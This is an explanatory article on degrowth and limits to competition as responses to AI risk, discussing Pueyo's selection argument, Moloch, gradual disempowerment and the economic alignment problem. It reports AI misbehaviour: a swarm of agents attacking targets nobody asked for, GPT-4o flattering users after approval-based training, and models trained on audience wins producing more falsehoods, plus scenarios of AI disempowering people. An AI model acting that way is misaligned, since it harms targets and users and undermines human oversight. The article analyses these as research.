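# Degrowth and limits on competition as a response to AI

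## What degrowth means and how it came to be applied to AI

Degrowth is a planned, democratic reduction of production and consumption in rich countries, meant to cut the use of energy and materials while protecting people's wellbeing. The word also refers to a field of academic research and to a social movement, most active in Europe, whose main concerns have been ecological damage and inequality. In recent years a few degrowth researchers have extended the argument to artificial intelligence. They hold that advanced AI is dangerous largely because companies and states build it in an economy organised around growth and competition, and that the remedy is to limit both. Many other people who fear advanced AI want to slow only AI and would welcome faster growth in the rest of the economy.

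### Growth in money and growth in materials

Gross domestic product, or GDP, is the market value of all final goods and services an economy produces in a year. Throughput is the physical flow of energy and materials through an economy, such as the oil it burns and the ore it smelts. The two have mostly risen together, but Pueyo (2018) notes in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* that GDP could keep rising through trade in online services without any growth in throughput. Economists call it relative decoupling when GDP rises faster than resource use or emissions, and absolute decoupling when GDP rises while they fall. The rebound effect works against decoupling because when a process becomes more efficient, it also becomes cheaper, so people use more of it and part of the saving disappears.

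Degrowth aims first to reduce throughput. According to Pueyo, its advocates agree that indefinite growth in biophysical terms is impossible and that growth in GDP is not always desirable. *A call for psychological and behavioural science on degrowth* (Krpan, Basso and colleagues, 2025) defines degrowth as a "democratically planned reduction of unnecessary production and consumption". Under this definition, people decide what is unnecessary through a democratic plan. This distinguishes degrowth from a recession, in which output falls without anyone having chosen what to cut or who will bear the loss. Degrowth.info, the movement's website, goes further, calling for a radical redistribution of power and wealth, a smaller material size for the global economy, and a shift in values towards care, solidarity and autonomy.

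Post-growth is the broader term, covering every view that rejects GDP growth as a goal for rich countries: degrowth, steady-state economics (which would hold the economy's physical size constant) and Doughnut economics (which aims to meet everyone's basic needs without exceeding any ecological limit). Some of these views do not call for a smaller economy. A government could pursue health and clean air instead of GDP growth, and accept whatever growth resulted.

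*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) briefly sets out three standard reasons post-growth scholars give for dropping growth as a goal: economic activity depends closely on energy and material use, further income does little for people's wellbeing once they have what they need, and growth rates in wealthy nations have been falling steadily. The review *Post-growth* (Kallis, Hickel and O'Neill, 2025) opens with the same concerns, that further growth in high-income countries may not be "environmentally sustainable, socially beneficial, or economically achievable".

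Of these reasons, only the dependence on energy and materials makes growth harmful. *A response to the Financial Times*, on the website of the degrowth economist Timothée Parrique, argues that producing more makes it harder to bring environmental pressure down to a sustainable level, and that the task would be easier in an economy that did not grow and much easier in one that shrank. The claim about wellbeing is weaker, since it implies only that growth in rich countries is pointless. Falling growth rates are a weaker reason still, because they show only that growth should not be relied on, and AI could reverse the fall. O'Neill and colleagues themselves report forecasts that range from an extra few percent of GDP over a decade to "explosive" growth, in which AI speeds up the production of ideas and replaces human labour. If the high forecasts came true, the objection that growth is fading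 would no longer apply, and the objection about energy and materials would become far more pressing.

### What degrowth advocates think of technology

Pueyo reports that degrowth advocates hold diverse views on technology. O'Neill and colleagues describe the common position as selective, adopting a technology where it suits its context, where the people it affects govern it democratically, and where it is "convivial". They take this term from the social critic Ivan Illich, who contrasted tools that a user can control with tools that make the user dependent. Post-growth scholars reject the beliefs that technological change is inevitable and that it is always good. The literature does not oppose technology in general, and degrowth by itself is no reason to oppose research on better solar panels, for example.

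Applied to AI, this selectiveness leads people to question particular projects. Common Dreams' *Road Maps for a Finite Planet* (2026), an advocate's account of the movement, describes a citizens' assembly on degrowth in Gijón, an industrial town in northern Spain, where a participant raised the regional government's support for a giant data centre. People worried about the centre's demand for water and energy, and about the public's lack of say in the decision. They also asked who would benefit, and nobody at the meeting believed the official answer that local workers would. DegrowthUK (2026), an account on the social network Mastodon, refused AI more flatly, adding the tag "No_AI" when it shared an article on AI and degrowth.

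Some in the degrowth movement do not see data centres as the main issue. Truthdig's *The Case for Digital Degrowth*, an excerpt from a book of nearly the same name, argues that critics often grossly overstate the environmental impact of AI and data centres. It says that this impact is sharpest locally, and that the larger global problem is how the digital economy as a whole adds to economic growth and how unequally people share in the proceeds. By this reasoning, a data centre running entirely on clean power could still do harm by enabling consumption elsewhere.

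### The vocabulary of AI risk

None of this yet concerns the danger that AI might escape human control, which comes from a separate literature with its own terms.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. AI agents are systems that take actions on their own as well as answering questions. The Irish Times column *‘I told you so’ will be too late when it comes to AI* (2026) mentions a recent alignment failure in which a swarm of OpenAI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

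Superintelligence is AI that greatly outperforms people in nearly every kind of mental work. It goes beyond artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which can do almost any intellectual task a human can. The most discussed route from AGI to superintelligence is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. The column quotes Dario Amodei, who leads the AI company Anthropic, as writing that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because of its growing ability to build its successors.

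An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Most discussion of AI as an existential risk concerns extinction, but degrowth advocates can also appeal to the loss of potential. The opening post of *Pausing AI vs degrowth in rich countries*, a discussion thread on the EA Forum, does this by arguing that ecological collapse would clearly leave some people alive but might still permanently reduce humanity's prospects. How likely AI is to cause either outcome is a matter of opinion, even among specialists. In a 2023 survey that O'Neill and colleagues cite, about two thirds of computer scientists thought good outcomes from advanced AI more likely than bad ones, and 38% gave at least a 10% chance to a catastrophe such as human extinction.

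Researchers have usually treated alignment as a technical problem, but the degrowth writers who take superintelligence seriously think the economy in which AI is built matters as much. Pueyo argues that competition between firms could lead to disaster even if engineers solved the technical problem. O'Neill and colleagues argue that an economy devoted to growth will produce AI with the same aim. They claim that AI cannot be aligned with human wellbeing unless the economy that builds it is too, and they call this the economic alignment problem.

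### Three proposals under one name

People who discuss degrowth as a response to AI may mean any of three proposals. These have different arguments behind them and different supporters.

One approach is to limit the whole economy, by shrinking total production in rich countries or capping the energy and materials they may use. AI would then compete with other uses for a fixed supply. This is degrowth in the ordinary sense, and most of its supporters arrived at it without thinking about AI. Common Dreams reports two such large plans from 2026, one by the World Inequality Lab in Paris and one by a United Nations poverty expert with hundreds of collaborators. Both recommend shorter working hours and a shift of jobs from manufacturing into education, healthcare and other care work.

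Another approach is to change the rules of competition. This approach targets what an economy rewards and lets its total size follow from that. Pueyo relies on economic selection, the process by which firms or states that grow faster come to make up most of the economy, whatever anyone intended. If that process is the source of the danger, setting a few minimum rules and otherwise leaving competition alone will not be enough. Pueyo would instead have customers and public bodies favour firms that pay more in wages and use fewer resources, so that those firms prosper. Pueyo also expects weaker competitive pressure to slow technological change somewhat, as a side effect.

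The remaining proposal is an AI pause, which would halt or slow development of the most capable AI systems and leave the rest of the economy as it is. The column in The Irish Times argues that AI should be slowed because its risks are unknown, perhaps huge, and hard to contain. It compares AI with banking, drug manufacture and nuclear energy, which governments already regulate because they can do great damage. Such regulation is not usually considered degrowth. Proposals to limit AI alone can also come from the ecological side. *Beyond a moratorium* (2026), published on the nonprofit Post Carbon Institute's site Resilience, presents a "Limits to AI Act" meant to limit the threats AI poses to humanity and the natural world.

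Someone can consistently support an AI pause while opposing degrowth and leaving the rules of competition alone. For example, an economist might believe that superintelligence could kill everyone, and also that growth has done more for the poor than any other force in history. She could support a treaty that stops the training of the most capable AI models, but oppose any cap on national output because she wants more houses, vaccines and electricity. She could also see no need to limit competition in general, since rivalry between builders or solar-panel makers does not worry her. The opening post of *Pausing AI vs degrowth in rich countries* notes that critics dismiss an AI pause and degrowth in much the same words, as impossible and undesirable. A reply in the thread accepts the resemblance but objects that the feasibility of each policy is a separate question that depends on different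 facts.

A cap on the whole economy would not necessarily slow AI, because a country with a fixed energy budget could still give a rising share of it to data centres. A supporter of digital degrowth might also see a pause on advanced AI as a distraction from the larger problem.

The proposals do overlap on competition. The column describes competition between companies and between countries as the two biggest obstacles to a more careful approach, and one of the steps Amodei suggests is to let the leading AI companies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress. That would change the rules of competition for a single industry, whereas Pueyo proposes changing what every firm is rewarded for, so supporting one proposal does not imply supporting the other.

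### Effective altruists and rationalists

Much of the debate about existential risk from AI has taken place in two overlapping communities. Effective altruists use evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, and they meet online mainly on the EA Forum. Rationalists, who gather on the website LessWrong, are interested in reasoning well, and many of them have worried about superintelligence since long before it was a respectable subject.

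Their view of degrowth is worth having because they take the danger from AI seriously and also mostly favour economic growth, which is an unusual combination. When they reject degrowth, it is not because they think AI is harmless, and if one of them comes to prefer slower growth, it is unlikely to be out of prior sympathy with the environmental movement. The clearest case is Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the risk from superintelligence. In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (2013), he recalls growing up with the belief that growth was a huge part of human welfare and that advocates of "sustainable growth" lived in a dreamworld. ("FAI" stands for "friendly AI", an older name for AI whose goals are good for people.) He still thought the belief in growth was an excellent first approximation, but he doubted it in one special case, a race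 between safe and unsafe AI, in which a slower economy might leave more time for safety research.

### How the two subjects met

The literature that joins them is small. O'Neill and colleagues found only two earlier studies connecting post-growth research with AI: Pueyo's, and a later one by Marion Meyers, who assessed a type of machine learning against a framework built on Illich's idea of conviviality. SCNAT's *Artificial intelligence can boost economic growth in an unprecedented way*, an article based on Meyers's research, warns that today's investments in AI could lock society into infrastructure that damages the environment and depends on growth. Superintelligence is not what worries Meyers there, so the argument that growth makes AI uncontrollable rests on fewer works still. The main steps were these:

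- June 2013: Yudkowsky asked on LessWrong whether slower economic growth would improve the odds of a good outcome from AI.
- 2018: The *Journal of Cleaner Production* published Pueyo's thought experiment about superintelligence in a lightly regulated market economy, with degrowth as the alternative.
- 2021 to 2024: Contributors to the EA Forum argued over degrowth in a series of exchanges, including the thread that compared it with an AI pause.
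- February 2026: O'Neill and colleagues released the first version of their paper on the economic alignment problem.
- October 2026: Matthias Schmelzer and Steffen Lange's article "The case for AI degrowth", which DegrowthUK shared on 22 October, appeared in the journal *Nature Human Behaviour*.

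## The claim that competition selects for growth at people's expense

In his 2018 thought experiment, Pueyo assumes that engineers have solved the technical problem of alignment, so every AI system does what the firm running it wants. He also assumes that firms compete without government intervention. He concludes that people, including the firms' owners and managers, could still lose nearly everything, because firms that spend less on people grow faster and eventually make up almost the whole economy.

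### What the thought experiment assumes

The setting is what Pueyo calls a neoliberal economy, in which the government sees its main task as creating and supporting markets and otherwise stays out of their way. Firms face almost no political constraints, and almost no technical ones because superintelligence has pushed engineering of every kind close to its limits.

Economists usually assume that firms maximise profit. Pueyo draws instead on three less orthodox schools (institutionalist, post-Keynesian and evolutionary economics), whose members hold that firms in capitalist markets tend to maximise their growth rate. One explanation is that managers enjoy running bigger companies. Pueyo thinks this is not enough, because a big corporation's bureaucracy has motives of its own, opaque algorithms make more and more of its decisions, and firms shape what the people inside them want. He puts more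 weight on economic selection, which he likens to natural selection.

On this account, a firm's growth depends mainly on its retained earnings, the money it has left after paying everyone else. In an invented example, two firms each start with capital of 100 and earn 12 a year for every 100 of capital, after unavoidable costs. One pays an extra 2 of that to its workers and owners and reinvests 10, so it grows by 10% a year. The other pays out 7 and reinvests 5, so it grows by 5%.

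| Years passed | Reinvesting firm | Generous firm | Reinvesting firm's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 20 | 673 | 265 | 72% |
| 50 | 11,739 | 1,147 | 91% |
| 100 | 1,378,061 | 13,150 | 99% |

After 20 years the reinvesting firm is about 2.5 times as large as the other. Neither firm has changed its policy, but the economy as a whole now pays out proportionally much less because the reinvesting firm makes up more of it. A third firm that paid out nothing extra would grow by 12% a year and overtake both.

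People who defend growth can also use these numbers. The generous firm never shrinks, and its yearly payments rise from 7 to about 19 after 20 years. But after about 27 years, the reinvesting firm has so much more capital that its total payments to people overtake the generous firm's. If selection stopped there, people would eventually be better off with the faster-growing firm. Pueyo therefore has to show that payments to people keep falling towards nothing, or that the money they still receive buys very little, and he argues for both.

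### The equation and where selection pushes it

Pueyo writes the retained earnings of all firms together as:

**RE = F(R, L, K) − wL − (i + δ)K − g**

In words, firms keep what is left of their output after paying workers, owners, lenders and taxes, and replacing worn-out equipment. In the original, most of the symbols are vectors (lists of numbers), because there are many kinds of resource, labour and capital. Pueyo also attaches a small E to F for the state of the environment, which affects how much firms can produce.

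| Symbol | Meaning | Where selection pushes it |
|---|---|---|
| RE | Earnings that firms keep in a year | As high as possible |
| F | Output that firms get from their inputs | As high as possible |
| R | Natural resources | Used more efficiently, and probably in greater total amounts |
| L | Human labour | Perhaps to zero, unless machines run short of materials |
| w | Wages | To the minimum for survival and work, or to zero if people cannot compete with machines |
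| K | Capital, including intelligent machines | Upwards, as firms reinvest |
| i | Dividends and interest paid to households | To zero |
| δ | Depreciation, the yearly loss of value of capital | Down, except where competition forces firms to replace equipment quickly |
| g | Net taxes paid to governments | To whatever level governments negotiate with firms |

Pueyo expects some taxes to remain, because even a government that exists only to serve markets needs revenue. He expects such a government to continue surveillance and policing with better machines, but to no longer have any reason to spend the money on people.

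Pueyo expects extreme efficiency to do little for the environment. Advanced technology could reduce most shortages to a shortage of energy, since with enough energy a firm could recover minerals that earlier industry had scattered, or make substitutes for scarce biological products. Nuclear fusion might then relax the limit on energy for a while. But all the energy an economy uses ends up as heat, and enough of it would warm the planet whatever its source. Because firms would pursue growth, he expects an extreme rebound effect that would disrupt ecosystems everywhere.

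Pueyo's forecast for labour differs from the usual one of mass unemployment. He reasons that human bodies consist of common elements that nature recycles, while most machines need minerals that are getting scarcer. If superintelligent devices turned out to be expensive to build, people could stay competitive in work that needs no great strength or intellect. Executives, scientists and artists would lose their positions, while some manual workers would keep theirs on survival wages. Pueyo adds that firms could use AI to make people crave both consumption and work, and he cites research linking advertising to longer hours and lower pay.

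### Why owners and managers would lose too

Most writers on superintelligence whom Pueyo discusses expect the owners of capital to become enormously rich. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* popularized the subject, also thought ordinary people could do well, because if GDP became astronomically large, even a tiny share of it would be a fortune.

Pueyo replies that money is worth only what it can buy. Suppose the economy grows a thousandfold, mostly in online services, while people's share of all income falls to a thousandth of what it was. Their income is unchanged. But if the supply of farmland is fixed, and buyers of every kind keep spending the same fraction of their income on it, its price rises a thousandfold. People can then afford only a thousandth of the land they used before. This case is deliberately extreme, since AI firms might have little use for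 farmland, but they would want energy and places to produce it. Pueyo points to the role of biofuels in famines of the 2000s, when fuel buyers competed with hungry people for the same crops.

Managers lose out because superintelligence outperforms people at jobs that demand large mental capacities. Owners could lose out too, because dividends leave a firm with less to reinvest. A firm with no effective owner, or one owned by other firms, could therefore grow faster than a firm with human shareholders. Owners now provide a service by deciding where capital should go, but Pueyo notes that automated systems already accounted for between half and two thirds of share trading in the United States, and he expects human judgment there to become redundant.

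Pueyo says that other firms would buy the output. A mine can sell ore to a steelworks, which sells steel to a maker of mining robots, which sells robots to the mine. Each has customers and revenue, and GDP rises because it counts the machines that firms buy. Pueyo says that such demand would serve no purpose and would persist only because selection favours the firms that grow fastest. He is unsure whether the economy as a whole would grow as fast as it could if every firm maximised its own growth.

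An economy without consumers is possible in accounting terms, since spending on investment is demand just as much as spending on food is. It is less clear why firms would keep investing. They now build factories because they expect somebody to buy what the factories make, and the final buyer is usually a consumer. Without consumers, firms would have to pursue growth for its own sake, so this part of the argument depends more than any other on Pueyo's view of what firms maximise.

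Rich owners can protect themselves from pollution and inequality, but in Pueyo's scenario they cannot protect themselves from being replaced. He finds some hope in this. He concludes that social movements could try to persuade owners that a less competitive economy is in their own interest, and that a few early converts might bring others along.

### Three obstacles to reform

Pueyo sees three obstacles to a natural response, which is to keep the competition and tax the winners. Governments would let superintelligent firms create wealth and require them to give some of it to everyone, or at least to a privileged group.

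One is that power is hard to take back once markets have it. Globalisation has already made governments compete with one another for business. People are coming to depend on computers in every part of life, and firms are getting better at shaping what voters want. He thinks the point of no return could come well before superintelligence.

Lawmakers may also not know how to write the rules. Pueyo quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who said in 2015 that nuclear regulation deals with objects and materials, while AI regulation would have to deal with a wide variety of software that nobody could yet describe. Russell also knew of no large movement calling for regulation, but that has since changed.

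The remaining obstacle comes from ecology. People who live off the profits of superintelligent firms would resemble biological parasites, which normally extract resources from hosts that exceed them in information and control. But parasites survive by reproducing fast enough to offset heavy losses, which people could not do. Pueyo concludes that any transfer of profits to humans, whether as dividends or through the state, would be "an ecological anomaly, likely to be unstable in a competitive framework".

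The analogy is weak, because pensioners and small shareholders already live off companies that know far more than they do, and the law keeps their position secure. The underlying reasoning is better. A firm that hands over part of its profits grows more slowly than one that does not. This gives firms a reason to escape a tax, but it does not show that a tax they cannot escape would be unstable. If a government taxes both firms in the earlier example enough to cut their growth by three percentage points, to 7% and 2%, then after 20 years the reinvesting firm is about 2.6 times as large as the generous one. That is almost the same ratio as before, and people have received the revenue. Selection depends on differences between competitors, so an equal burden on all of them hardly affects it. The instability has to come from evasion, lobbying, or firms and countries that the tax does not reach.

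Pueyo accepts that the automated firms might cooperate to manage a shared shortage of resources, but he sees no reason for them to leave any resources for people.

### How far the argument holds

The claim that firms maximise growth rests on economic theory, and Pueyo offers no data on whether the fastest-growing firms pay their workers and owners less. He says that growth maximisation is related to profit maximisation but not identical to it. For much of the argument the difference is small, because a firm that loses money cannot grow for long on retained earnings, so the fast growers must usually be profitable. The difference matters when a firm runs out of good investments. A profit-maximising firm then gives the spare money to its shareholders, while a growth-maximising firm keeps expanding. Many mature companies pay dividends and buy back their own shares, which fits profit maximisation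 better.

The equation also wrongly treats every payment to people as a pure cost. Firms get something in return for these payments, since investors supply capital because they expect to profit, and good wages attract good workers. A firm that cut investor payouts and wages to the minimum might well grow more slowly than a more generous rival. This is a large part of why two centuries of industrial competition have not driven wages in rich countries down to subsistence.

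Pueyo's assumption about technology removes that protection. If machines do everything better and more cheaply, people have nothing to offer in exchange for their pay, and generosity becomes a pure cost, as in the equation. The thought experiment is therefore a claim about what competition would do once people were no longer useful, and we can learn little from it about the present economy, where they still are.

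The claim that shareholders lose is harder to accept. If a company pays no dividend but its shareholders can still vote to start paying one, they have only postponed their income, and their shares may be worth more as a result. For shareholders to lose, they must lose control of their companies, or firms without owners must drive out firms that have them. Nonprofits are firms without owners, and they have not displaced shareholder-owned companies in most industries. They struggle to raise capital because few people will invest for no return. Pueyo suggests that firms could manipulate investors into wanting less, which is possible but speculative. The claim matters for his politics too, because his hope of winning over the rich depends on their believing that they would share everyone else's fate.

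The largest gap in Pueyo's argument concerns legislators. He does not explain in detail how elected governments would come to tax firms only for the benefit of firms, because he defines the neoliberal scenario as one in which they do. A thought experiment can legitimately assume that politics fails and show what follows, but it cannot show that politics will fail. Pueyo's only support for that claim is the three obstacles to reform, which he describes in a few sentences each. Without them, his conclusion is that superintelligence would be disastrous in a society that had already decided not to govern it.

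### "Meditations on Moloch" and "The Future of Human Evolution"

Writers with no interest in degrowth had described much the same process before Pueyo. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and a leading rationalist blogger, published "Meditations on Moloch" in 2014. He takes the name from a poem by Allen Ginsberg, in which the god Moloch stands for everything monstrous in modern civilisation, and uses it for competition that nobody can coordinate to stop. In *Moloch Hasn't Won*, Zvi counts fourteen scenarios in Alexander's essay that end in a bad equilibrium. In one, fishermen would all gain if everyone fitted a filter to keep their water clean, but they cannot punish those who refuse. In another, rats on a crowded island give up everything except competing and consuming, because the rats that do anything else die out.

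They share a form close to Pueyo's selection argument. Competitors pursue a single advantage and get a chance to gain more of it by sacrificing something else they care about. Those who take the chance prosper, and the rest copy them or disappear. Eventually everyone is in the same relative position as before but has lost what they sacrificed.

Alexander explains better than Pueyo why competition has not ruined us already. He lists four restraints: spare resources, physical limits, coordination, and the fact that firms and politicians must please people in order to win. If a plantation's coffee is too bad, customers will go elsewhere, and if it treats its pickers too badly, they will leave. But a cheap coffee-picking robot would end the plantation's need for pickers, and with it this reason to treat them decently. Alexander expects technology to gradually remove most of these restraints.

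Alexander's remedy is very different from Pueyo's. He doubts that a community can protect itself by withdrawing from competition, since outsiders who keep competing will eventually overwhelm it. He wants humanity to build a single superintelligence that shares human values and is powerful enough to end the competition for good. Solving alignment therefore leads to a good outcome in his picture but a bad one in Pueyo's, because Pueyo assumes there will be many superintelligent systems, each aligned with a different firm and still competing with the others.

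Some of Alexander's readers thought he was too gloomy. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, on the blog Nintil, agrees that many of the world's problems come from how people respond to incentives, but maintains that people can make progress if they try hard enough. A reply on LessWrong, titled *Moloch*, considers a scenario in which "ems", computer emulations of human minds, compete until they have lost every human quality. It argues that a small amount of coordination might lead to a much better outcome, in which humans and human-like ems own the capital while unconscious software does the work. Pueyo thinks selection would destroy this arrangement, because it requires firms to keep paying owners who contribute nothing. Whether it could last depends on whether the law continues to protect those owners' property.

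Bostrom raised the issue ten years before Alexander, in "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004). He questioned the belief that evolution tends to produce things we value. Humour, art and play may have spread because they helped our ancestors attract mates and allies, and in a future economy they might be a handicap. In one scenario, beings that do nothing but work outcompete those that enjoy themselves. In another, uploaded minds hand over one mental function after another to more efficient software, until the economy is thriving but nobody is conscious.

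Bostrom's remedy is a singleton, his term for a world order with a single decision-making authority at the top. It could be a democratic world government, and it need not plan everything. It could use taxes and subsidies so that beings who care about more than competing are no longer at a disadvantage. Pueyo also wants to redirect selection, by getting customers and public bodies to reward firms that treat people well. Bostrom thinks the control must be global, because anyone outside it could go on competing, while Pueyo hopes to build it up from changed values and democratic control of markets. Bostrom's version deals better with competitors who refuse to join, but it requires a concentration of power that most degrowth advocates would find alarming.

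### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest recent account of the mechanism. It argues that economies and states have served people tolerably well only while they depended on people, so ordinary progress in AI is enough for the mechanism to operate, even without a neoliberal government or a sudden leap to superintelligence.

In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and for over a century about 60% of GDP has gone to pay for labour. People have money to spend mainly because they can do useful work, and firms make what people want because people have money. If AI did the work, people would earn less and firms would have less reason to make what they want. A firm that kept close human supervision of its AI systems would fall behind rivals that let the systems decide. Workers would have less reason to train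 for jobs that AI might soon take, and so would become easier to replace.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes that Pueyo treats as one. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich, perhaps richer than today, through shares or a basic income, but they direct less and less of the economy. GDP would boom, and most economic activity might eventually serve AI systems. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to meet basic needs in a wealthy economy. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which maps possible routes to an AI catastrophe, describes a simple version of this second outcome, in which AI comes into wide use, people lose their jobs, and they can no longer afford to survive.

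Pueyo's scenario is the absolute kind. The relative kind requires only that machines replace people in most work and most decisions. It can happen without dividends falling to zero or firms preferring growth to profit. It is also harder to see as a disaster. Kulveit and colleagues call it an enormous loss of human potential even if nobody's living standard falls, but a reader who cares mainly about living standards may disagree.

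Their discussion of the state also covers some of what Pueyo leaves out. Governments have had practical reasons to educate their citizens and listen to them, because citizens pay the taxes and staff the army and the police. Governments funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to give them less say. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would be in a similar position, and its automated police would not refuse orders. Redistribution would then leave people dependent on the state's goodwill when the state had the least reason to show any. Pueyo expects firms to bargain their taxes down, but even if they failed, a large public income would not guarantee that people benefited.

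Kulveit and colleagues recommend measuring how much influence people are losing, preventing AI systems from accumulating too much of it, strengthening human control over institutions, and learning how to align whole social systems. None of these recommendations calls for a smaller economy. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

The philosopher Petr Jedlička thinks that scenarios of this kind leave out the people who would resist. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he examines *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar account by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, and objects that in both, each loss of human influence makes the next one easier and nothing counteracts the trend. He finds it implausible that a society would slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition, since people interpret what is happening to them and organise against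 it. He borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which a new technology opens a door and people still decide whether to walk through.

Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. They ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. That is a reason to expect resistance to be difficult, but their account should still include it. The criticism applies more strongly to Pueyo, whose scenario excludes political opposition by definition. However, he also hopes that the rich will change sides once they understand the danger, which is the kind of feedback Jedlička wants.

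Opposition might not make the transition safe. Jedlička argues that the expectation of superintelligence alone could cause social upheaval before the technology arrives, and that the worst disruption might come from conflict over AI.

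## The claim that a growth economy produces AI that pursues growth

Pueyo assumed that engineers had solved alignment and asked how competition would affect the use of obedient machines. O'Neill and colleagues describe an economic alignment problem that would arise earlier, while developers were still trying to align the AI. They write that if companies develop artificial general intelligence in an economy organized around endless growth, "we would be training the AI to pursue exponential growth as a goal". A superintelligent AI with that goal might treat people as resources for its own expansion.

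Products often lack the goals of the people who make them. A company that makes pacemakers wants profit, and its government wants GDP to rise, but the pacemaker only keeps a heart beating. The argument therefore needs an explanation of how a growth economy would give AI the goal of growth.

O'Neill and colleagues make a weak claim and a much stronger one. The weak claim is that commercial pressure shortens safety work and leads companies to design products around what sells. They say, for example, that the incentives of competition, profit and speed conflict with safety. The strong claim is that building AI in a growth economy in effect trains it to pursue endless growth. Evidence for the weak claim does not establish the strong one, because a careless or greedy company can still build AI that does not pursue growth.

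### Commercial pressure and the over-agreeable ChatGPT

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and began withdrawing the update within days because it flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. In the last stage of training, the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and OpenAI adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Users sometimes favour answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes this signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

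Measures of popularity also influenced the decision to release the update. Drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT daily or weekly had become an important measure. One candidate, known internally as HH, stood out in trials because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return daily. The team responsible for the chatbot's tone thought HH felt off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

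The accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, the usual term for this kind of flattery. Three employees told the reporters that the tone team had set up a chat channel to discuss the problem. By both accounts, OpenAI's release checks included no test for sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

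This is good evidence that commercial measures can shape a model's behaviour. OpenAI used users' approval in training the model and their return rate in deciding to release it, which led to a model that told people what they wanted to hear. It is less clear that the desire for profit was responsible, because a charity running a free chatbot would also want to know which answers people found helpful and might well have added the same thumbs-up signal. In its first statement, reproduced in a forum post titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, a mistake that any developer could make.

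Commercial pressure also helped to correct the error, since users complained at once and OpenAI wanted to keep them. But the correction was only partial. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company went back to a version from March that its chief executive, Sam Altman, also considered too sycophantic, because an earlier one would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. In October, after OpenAI had introduced a safer model that some users found cold, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the company was under more competitive pressure than ever before. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. This is closer to what O'Neill and colleagues fear, because a growth target now conflicted with a safer design.

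The case provides less evidence about whether commercial pressure shortens safety work. OpenAI lacked a test it could have built, but neither account shows that it left the test out to save time or money.

One episode also cannot show whether training on approval generally makes models less honest. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested this with small versions of two open models, Qwen and Llama. Each model wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. Twenty simulated people, played by another AI model, chose between pairs of messages, and El and Zou trained the writers on the winners. In one version of the training, the writers also learned to predict what the audience would think of each message. Another model then checked the messages for false or harmful content. The results for that version include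 these:

| Model and task | Win rate against its untrained self | False messages before training | False messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

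Falsehoods usually increased, even though the instructions told the models to be truthful. Some relative increases were large (189% for Qwen's social media posts), but most messages stayed accurate. Success and dishonesty were also less closely linked than the paper's title suggests. Qwen's sales pitches became more deceptive while winning almost no extra customers, and Llama's social media posts became more popular and more accurate. The simulated audience was a reasonable stand-in for people in the one case El and Zou checked, where human readers preferred the trained Llama's sales pitch in 56% of 925 comparisons.

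The election task does not involve commerce. Candidates would still want votes in an economy that had stopped growing, and a model trained to win those votes might still learn to mislead. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence for changing the rules for how people compete for approval than for capping total output.

### Whether growth could become an AI's goal

GDP cannot serve as an ordinary training signal. Developers need to score a great many individual answers or finished tasks, but statisticians publish GDP only a few times a year, and a single chatbot answer has no measurable effect on it.

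A company could ask for growth by putting an AI agent in charge of a business and telling it to raise revenue as fast as possible. This is plausible, and a very capable agent that took the instruction literally could do great harm. But the goal would come from the instruction, and the same company, in the same economy, could instead ask its agent to fill in an accurate tax return.

A model might also absorb the goal from its training text, since many of the people who wrote that text think growth is good. But the text also includes plenty of writing by environmentalists and monks, and O'Neill and colleagues offer no evidence that models adopt one view over the other. Pueyo makes a different argument, that economic selection could produce growth if the firms with the most profitable AI expand fastest. This could happen even if no machine has growth as its goal.

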